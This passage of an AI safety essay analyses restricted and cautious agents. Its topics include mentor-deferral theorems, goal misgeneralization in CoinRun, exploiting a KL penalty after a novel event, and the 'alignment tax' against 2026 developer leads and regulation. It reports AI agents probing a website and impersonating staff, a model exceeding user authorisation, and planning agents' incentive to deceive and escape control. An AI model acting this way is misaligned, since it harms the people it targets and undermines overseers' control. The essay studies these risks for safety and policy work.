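Other researchers have proved stronger results about asking for help by making narrower assumptions. They start with the problem of traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, the first action earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the second leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so every algorithm does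 terribly in at least one of them.

Kosoy's agent avoids traps by deferring to a mentor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world works and how the mentor behaves, and permanently discards any whose probability falls too low. At regular intervals, it randomly draws one of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it defers if the mentor would never take that action under any one of the other remaining hypotheses.

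The mentor must never take an action that ruins the agent's long-term prospects, and in every situation it must have more than some minimum probability, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. Under these conditions, Kosoy proves that total regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), where H is the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and that the number of deferrals very probably grows no faster than about H^(1/4). If H becomes 10,000 times as long, the upper limit on average loss per step falls to a tenth, and the limit on the total number of deferrals rises only about tenfold.

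Kosoy measures regret here against the best possible policy instead of the mentor's, so the agent can end up far better than its mentor. Suppose a mentor takes the best action 2% of the time and otherwise does something harmless. The mentor would complete a ten-step plan correctly about once in 10^17 attempts, but Kosoy's agent could learn to do it routinely. Of the results on asking for help, this one best answers the worry that asking keeps an agent at its mentor's level. A discovery only has to consist of steps that the mentor might take, which is plausible even for a proof that no mentor could find.

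However, the theorem requires the mentor's chance of taking a fatal action to be exactly zero. The agent treats any action the mentor might take as safe, so it would treat a fatal action as safe even if the mentor had only a one-in-a-billion chance of taking it. Kosoy has worked out the details only for mentors with zero chance of taking a fatal action.

The regret bound also worsens quickly as the list of hypotheses grows. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions, ε = 1% and a value of 10 for the term covering losses from recoverable mistakes, the bound is uninformative until H exceeds about 5 × 10^15 steps, even if the unknown constant in front is only 1. That many steps would take about 160 years at a million steps a second. A list of 100 hypotheses would also be very short for a research problem.

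Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an agent can transfer what it has learned between similar situations, so they don't need a list of hypotheses about the world. They describe each situation by n numbers and use these to define a distance between situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby situation, the extra risk is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. The agent aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole run nearly as reliably as the mentor would.

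They prove that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an agent that asks about a vanishing share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections of 100 steps each, and the agent asks only 1,000 questions over the million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which makes about 450,000 wrong steps. If each wrong step carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

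Plaut and colleagues also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes aren't fatal. Under this assumption, the agent's total extra risk and the share of steps on which it asks for help both go to zero as the run gets longer.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and made every decision from then on, so any lasting damage the agent does early counts against it. The guarantees for BoMAI and the Golden Handcuffs agent don't count such damage.

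The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions. The agent takes the predicted action if it has already asked the mentor about a similar enough situation and the mentor took that action there. Otherwise it asks. It also asks at random times so that its predictions keep improving.

The agent has to ask many questions when situations are complicated. In the 2024 paper, the number of questions over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The later paper lowers the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2). Ignoring all constants, this gives the following figures.

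| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of the first billion steps with a question | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.6% | 10^8 |
| 3 | 7% | 10^16 |
| 10 | 39% | 10^44 |

Describing the state of a research project would surely take more than ten numbers. These are worst-case bounds, and a good way of encoding situations could reduce n. But it is hard to say what makes two research problems similar, since two conjectures can differ by one word and need completely different proofs.

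This agent also can't outperform its mentor. It learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses rewards, so it can't detect when another plan would work better. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor because it plans, but it needs much stronger assumptions about the mentor.

### Agents that ask too late

All of these guarantees require the agent to notice when it is in an unfamiliar situation. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trained agent does this in CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right. The agent learned to run right, and when the researchers moved the coin, it ignored the coin and kept running right. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a wrong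 goal that happened to match the right one during training.

A second agent, trained on the levels with the moved coin, served as the mentor. The first agent asked it for an action whenever a measure of unfamiliarity crossed a threshold. Five of the measures tested relied on the agent's uncertainty about its next action. Two others applied an anomaly-detection program to either the screen image or the agent's internal representation of it. Trinh and colleagues ran each method on 1,000 different levels.

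Agents using any of the methods for asking for help reached the coin more often than an agent with no help. But the agents that relied on uncertainty about their actions mostly asked at the wall at the far right, after passing the coin, and rarely when they came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five uncertainty measures, and about as well as the anomaly detectors.

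The researchers also trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to ask for help, to find out how much good timing could achieve. The controller that saw the picture asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It seemed to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both controllers did far better than every other method and even better than the mentor playing alone, so an agent and its mentor can together outperform the mentor if the agent asks at the right times. But developers normally can't train on the unfamiliar situations in advance.

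Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal representation doesn't contain the coin, because running right was enough during training. If so, no measure based on that representation could detect that the coin had moved. This is worrying for practical pessimistic agents. The ideal Golden Handcuffs agent responds to any new event that a short enough program can recognise, but a neural network may respond only to features that were useful in training.

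CoinRun is a very small test, and a large language model may not fail in the same way because it represents far more about its surroundings. Random asking succeeded in CoinRun, where one well-placed hint can put the agent back on course. That success isn't reassuring for tasks where a single wrong step is fatal, because an agent that asks at random 10% of the time will take that step without asking nine times out of ten.

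### Cheaper forms of caution

Mentors are expensive, so developers have a reason to look for ways to make agents cautious without them. The usual way is to keep an agent close to a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers train a language model to predict human text and then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for choosing text to which the original model assigns low probability. According to the paper, all leading language models had been made this way.

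Some of this restraint doesn't make a model less useful. Cohen and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Gao and colleagues trained models on a simplified reward and also measured the real reward it stood for. As the models moved away from the original model, the real reward rose and then fell. Stopping near the peak therefore makes a model both more cautious and more useful than training it further.

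But the penalty gets unreliable with a very capable agent, because the imitator only predicts what people would do. In a new situation, a good Bayesian imitator gives some probability to actions that the people it imitates would never take, and an agent seeking reward can choose among those actions.

The proof uses an event that hasn't happened yet. One of the imitator's hypotheses is that people will behave normally until the event and then do whatever earns nearly the most reward. No evidence so far counts against it. If describing the event and the change takes 100 extra bits, this hypothesis stays at least 2^-100 times as probable as the ordinary one. The agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward for the rest of its life, at a total penalty of about 100 bits. A limit of 0.001 bits per step allows ten times that penalty over a million steps.

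The same kind of hypothesis makes the pessimistic agents avoid a simple new event. An agent kept close to an imitator has more freedom after such an event, because the imitator's predictions of what people would do are uncertain.

Collecting more human data hardly helps. The penalty needed to reach near-maximal reward grows only as the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

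The researchers tested whether this applies in practice by using reinforcement learning to train an agent tied to the language model Mixtral. Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this. They call the outcome bad but not catastrophic. The experiment supports part of their argument, but it doesn't test another claim the argument needs, that plans earning nearly the most reward are simple.

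The proposed fix is to replace the ordinary imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. This changes the rule from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this solves the problem, but the agent then needs a mentor again, and the version with proofs takes too much computation to test.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the caution in the reward instead. They first train a reward model in the usual way, to predict which answers people prefer. To make it pessimistic, they repeatedly have a language model pick the answers that score highest under the current reward model, then adjust the reward model in response. Finally, they train the language model to score as high as it can on the pessimistic reward model. In principle, this last step needs no penalty for straying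 from the original language model, because the scores are already cautious.

Ebtekar and Cohen cite this method as evidence that people can train pessimism into neural networks. It also takes much less of a mentor's time than deferral, because it needs no mentor once training is finished. But Xu and colleagues' pessimism is about how people would rate an answer, so an agent could be pessimistic enough about its ratings and still cause an event that nobody had thought to rate.

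### When a question is worth its price

Leaving aside what the agent learns from the answer, asking the mentor pays if

(agent's chance of error − mentor's chance of error) × damage from an error > cost of asking.

Suppose a question takes ten minutes of an expert's time, which costs $25 at $150 an hour. The agent would be wrong 5% of the time and the expert 1%. If an error would ruin $100,000 worth of medicine, asking prevents $4,000 in losses on average. If an error would waste $200 of computing, asking prevents only $8 in losses on average, less than the $25 it costs. If the expert would also be wrong 5% of the time, asking doesn't reduce the average loss, however bad the error.

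Caution therefore has few drawbacks in work such as running a chemical plant or maintaining a hospital's computers. Errors there are serious, competent mentors exist, and most days resemble earlier ones, so the agent should need to ask for help less and less. The same is true of some research work, such as operating expensive equipment or deciding whether an experiment may touch a live system.

Deferring to a mentor greatly slows work on tasks that are beyond any mentor. Suppose a problem has many untried approaches, each takes a week to test, and 2% of them would work. An agent willing to try them would need about a year on average. A strongly pessimistic agent leaves each new approach to its mentor, so the search goes no faster than if the mentor worked alone. If a failed approach only wastes a week, this delay has no benefit, but the agent can't assume that failure is so harmless. Kosoy's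 result offers a partial solution, for discoveries made up of steps that an expert might take.

Designing an unrestricted successor is harder still. No mentor has done it, so the mentor's advice may be little better than the agent's own judgement, and a mistake could be impossible to undo. Plaut and colleagues write that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. A developer who took that advice would not use a restricted agent to design an unrestricted successor, which is the use Cohen most hoped for.

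## Would developers accept a less capable agent?

We can measure what a restricted agent gives up by how long rivals have been able to do the same work without restrictions. If a restricted agent released today can do only what unrestricted agents could do ten weeks ago, its alignment tax is a ten-week delay. A developer could accept that delay and stay ahead if its lead were six months, but not if it were six weeks.

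### How long leads last

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, counts 17 changes of the top-scoring model between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader held first place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before February 2024, and no later model has led for 100 days.

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, which gives a simple way to turn a loss of capability into a delay:

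delay in years = index points lost ÷ 14

By this formula, seven weeks corresponds to about two points. A restriction that lowered an agent's score by four points would put the agent 15 weeks behind.

The seven-week figure understates how long developers' leads last, because in eight of the 17 changes the new top model came from the same developer as the old one. OpenAI held the top place from April to November 2025 with four successive models, and again from December 2025 to June 2026 with four more. A better measure of a lead is how long a different developer took to match the leading model's score. The table shows this for five of OpenAI's models, based on Epoch AI's published scores.

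| Leading model | First rival to match its score | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (December 2024) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 (April 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

OpenAI passed Google's two leading models after only 16 and 23 days. So OpenAI has often had a lead of three or four months, which is at the low end of what Cohen expected in 2020, and other developers' leads have been much shorter.

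These figures are rough. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so a difference of two points is well within the error. Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of the data and 0.3 points behind it in another. The conversion from points to time is also unreliable. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months. The formula would convert 8 points into nearly seven months.

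A lead on the index is also different from a lead in dangerous capability, which Cohen's argument requires. Epoch AI scores skill at cyberattack and defence on a separate index, and a developer could be well ahead on one index and level with its rivals on the other. The dates are release dates, and a developer may have used a model privately for some time before releasing it.

Nobody has scored a boxed or pessimistic agent, so the size of the delay is unknown. Testing a boxed language model this way would probably overstate its usefulness, because a self-contained exam question needs no live data or outside experiments. High scores don't guarantee useful work from unrestricted agents either. In November 2026, researchers tried six models on real tasks from their own organisation, and none met the standard they expect of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The six included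 the index's top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

How much a developer could do with a given lead depends on the work. Seven weeks is long enough for more than 2,000 half-hour experiments in a row, like those Chen and colleagues' agents ran, but too short for even one of the two-month tests in the earlier cancer example.

### When the tax is money

A higher running cost can also be expressed as a delay. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). If a restriction had tripled the newer model's running cost without lowering its score, it would still have done better on this test than the unrestricted model released about eleven weeks earlier, and been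 no more expensive.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a restriction that requires human operators, because their pay doesn't fall when computing gets cheaper. In the earlier example of Anthropic's nine agents, operators brought the tax to about 670%. If the agents' costs fell from $18,000 to $6,000 and the operators still cost $120,000, the tax would be 2,000%. Faster agents would need fewer operator hours, but a developer couldn't count on those hours falling as quickly as the price of computing.

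Large differences in cost don't always drive a developer out of the market. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the same test at a twentieth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public that same week. Customers evidently don't choose their AI by its cost on one benchmark. But the comparison was only days old and came from OpenAI, so it can't show that customers would accept such a difference for long.

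### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have as its models get more capable, and dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence for Christiano's side, because a developer with a strong public commitment to safety made its restraint depend on its lead.

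The events of the following autumn are harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and in September it paused much more. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with its main point. But the only step Anthropic committed to taking on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its proposals for slowing down depended on other developers and governments joining in.

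Development sped up again within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it scrapped the earlier version. It had resumed training by then, but only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in a heated battle" for business customers. Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold each year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and had reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

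So OpenAI accepted a delay about as long as the median model stayed at the top of the index, and its next model was still one of the two highest scorers. A developer can evidently give up several weeks and recover. It is less clear that OpenAI would accept a permanent restriction, because it would lose much more than it does from a pause.

Suppose two equally good developers take turns releasing a model every seven weeks, and each new model is the best in the world until the next one. If one developer skips a turn, it loses seven weeks at the top and then carries on as before. But if it adopts a restriction that permanently lowers its models' scores by two index points, about seven weeks of progress, each of its new models only matches the model its rival released seven weeks earlier, so it never leads again. If the restricted models also improve more slowly, at 10 points a year instead of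 14, they would fall behind by another 15 weeks every year.

OpenAI also kept selling its existing models while it held back the new one, and it decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to continue. A developer that committed to boxed agents would have neither advantage. The pauses are therefore good evidence that developers will accept delays for safety after an alarming incident, but weak evidence that they would choose a permanently weaker design.

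The internet cut-off may be more informative because it continued after the pause. It is a partial box, and OpenAI tolerated it in the middle of a race. However, it applied to training, and the resulting product is meant to operate computers and work through long tasks. The cut-off also let the models plan as far ahead as their training taught them to.

### Are the leading laboratories interested in bounded systems?

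Some proponents of bounded AI, which is deliberately left incapable of certain dangerous things, argue that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no interest in it. They think these companies see general superintelligence as the best way to get the benefits of AI, and so will pursue whichever capabilities look most profitable and pay for only as much safety as they need to keep making money. The proponents still hope that a successful bounded system could change people's minds about the AI race.

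The companies' main products fit this description. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects". Astra is also the company's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. According to InfoCity, OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring and tightening its filters on dangerous requests. OpenAI apparently chose to watch a more capable agent more closely rather than keep it away from AI research or limit how far ahead it plans.

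But "no interest" is too strong. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is extremely useful, and nobody expects it to take over the world. Researchers at the company also developed MONA. OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses that could use it to fix their own weaknesses, as Semafor reported, and Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting who could use an agent, which is much easier to undo than a limit on the agent itself.

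So far, laboratories have accepted limits that have little downside or look temporary. AlphaFold's inability to write an email, for example, doesn't make it less useful for predicting protein structures. No leading company has given up long-range planning or outside access in its main product for the sake of safety, which adopting a boxed agent would require.

### Restricted agents inside a laboratory

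A laboratory could use boxed agents internally for selected jobs, such as searching for training methods that reduce deception, and go on selling its ordinary products. Leike's argument for sufficiency applies to this kind of use, where a tax of several hundred per cent might be tolerable.

Developers also have practical reasons to isolate agents that do research. In October 2026, during an outside company's alignment evaluation, AI agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, but a laboratory that had to apologise for such an incident every month would start to want its agents in a sealed room.

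The laboratory already has a more capable agent. Its alignment researchers could use the unrestricted model on the same computers, get results sooner and tell themselves that monitoring was good enough. Their colleagues who develop new models would be using it. Suppose unrestricted agents double the speed of capabilities research, while boxed agents make alignment research only 30% faster. After a year, capabilities would have advanced by two years of work at the old speed, and alignment by 1.3 years. The laboratory could make up some of the difference by running more boxed agents, but only on work that it can divide among them and for which it can find enough operators.

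Proponents of bounded AI also think people don't understand alignment research well enough to hand all of it to such a system, so they would use bounded systems only for the parts that people can oversee or check. This fits the earlier evidence on judging research, and the restrictions also reduce an agent's usefulness least on those parts. Restricted agents seem most likely to come into use this way, because a single laboratory could start without anyone else's agreement.

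### Safety as a selling point

If a safety technique made agents better products, competition would encourage developers to adopt it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* offers evidence for this in addition to the success of human feedback. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that training models to be helpful and harmless also made large ones more capable. Only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, became less capable. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 as a sign that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, instead of only the final answer, improves both its ability and its resistance to misuse.

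That second example comes close to a restricted design, since MONA also approves individual steps. But a developer that rewards good reasoning steps can still reward the final result too, which MONA rules out, and presumably will if that makes the model stronger.

One commenter's objection to the post concerned an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but also checking whether it is ethical takes a little longer, which puts the agent at a small disadvantage. The same distinction applies to an agent that asks a mentor for help. Customers would welcome questions that prevent expensive mistakes, but they gain nothing from extra questions meant to rule out a catastrophe that has never happened.

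Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if safe transformative AI remains much harder to build than dangerous transformative AI. The post's writers accepted this distinction but replied that techniques that improve both safety and capability would still be worth finding.

Some safety properties have commercial value. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it went beyond what the user had authorised, which any business would complain about. An agent that reliably asks before doing something irreversible should appeal to banks and hospitals for the same reason.

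How readily companies accept a less capable agent depends on who is harmed when an agent goes wrong. Suppose an unrestricted agent earns a company $100,000 a year, with a 1% chance of an accident costing $2 million. A more cautious agent earns $90,000, with a 0.1% chance of the same accident. If the company pays for the accident itself, the cautious agent is worth $88,000 on average and the unrestricted one $80,000, so the company buys the cautious one. If three quarters of the damage falls on other people, the figures become $89,500 and $95,000, and the company buys the unrestricted one. Almost all the harm from the loss of control that boxed agents are meant to prevent would fall on other people. Companies will therefore probably buy agents with cheaper and more visible kinds of caution, but not boxed agents.

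### A rule that binds everyone

A law could make developers take account of the damage to other people, or remove the competitive disadvantage altogether by restricting every developer at once. The most direct proposal is in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, *Science*, 2024). It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. A sufficiently capable one would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and tests would be unlikely to reveal this. The paper therefore proposes that governments forbid developers from building agents this capable and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

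Under this rule, a boxed agent wouldn't have to match the strongest unrestricted agent, because nobody could legally build that agent. BoMAI would probably be allowed, since it plans only to the end of an episode. The 2020 pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent plan much further ahead, so the rule, read strictly, would forbid them if they were capable enough. To permit them, lawmakers would have to exempt agents proven to be restrained in some way, and decide what counts as proof for a neural network.

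The law in force in 2026 requires much less. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. A developer can comply with both laws while building an agent that plans over months, has full internet access and never defers to anyone.

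Another part of the AI Act comes closest to making an operator or mentor a legal requirement. Under it, people must be able to oversee and stop AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. These duties depend on what a system is used for, not on how it plans, and the EU has postponed them until December 2027 and August 2028. In September 2026, two US lawmakers introduced the first bill to pause AI development, but Semafor called it largely symbolic.

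A national law would also not bind foreign rivals. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. At 14 points a year, seven months is about eight points. If an American law lowered every American developer's scores by more than that, Chinese developers could expect to overtake them, unless China adopted a similar rule. If it lowered scores by two or three points, American developers would stay ahead even at the narrowest gap on record. Developers could therefore accept a larger loss of capability under a law than one developer could accept alone, but foreign competition would still limit how large.

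Enforcement would also be difficult. Inspectors can count processors, but they can't easily tell how far ahead a network plans, and a government can't recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The proposal could still be useful, because training the most capable agents takes enormous data centres, and a government that controlled those centres could enforce a rule on the few companies that train them.

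### What would show that the tax is affordable

Researchers could measure the delay directly by running one recent model in two ways, once as its developer sells it and once with a sealed workspace, short episodes, and rewards or approval only from within the episode. Both versions would do the same real work, including some that needs outside data, much as Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's tasks. The researchers would then find the oldest unrestricted model that did the work as well as the restricted version. If that model was six weeks old, the delay would be about six weeks. A developer with GPT-5's lead of 103 days would stay well ahead despite that delay, and one with GPT-5.5 Pro's 47 days would barely stay ahead. If the matching model was a year old, no recent lead would be long enough, and restricted agents would be viable only if a law required them or if they were used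 inside a laboratory.

The test would have to cover several kinds of work, because the restrictions could make almost no difference to formal proofs but be ruinous for running a live service, and a single average would not show this. It would also have to count the operators' wages.

Developers' behaviour would be stronger evidence than any measurement. OpenAI's decision to train without internet access offers a natural test. If a rival overtakes OpenAI and stays ahead for several months, and OpenAI still keeps the restriction, at least one developer will have accepted a lasting loss for the sake of safety. If OpenAI restores access within weeks of falling behind, Christiano's prediction will look right even for a restriction much milder than a sealed room. For agents used inside a laboratory, the evidence would be a team that keeps giving its alignment research to boxed agents for a year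 or more, even though a faster unrestricted agent is available on the same computers.
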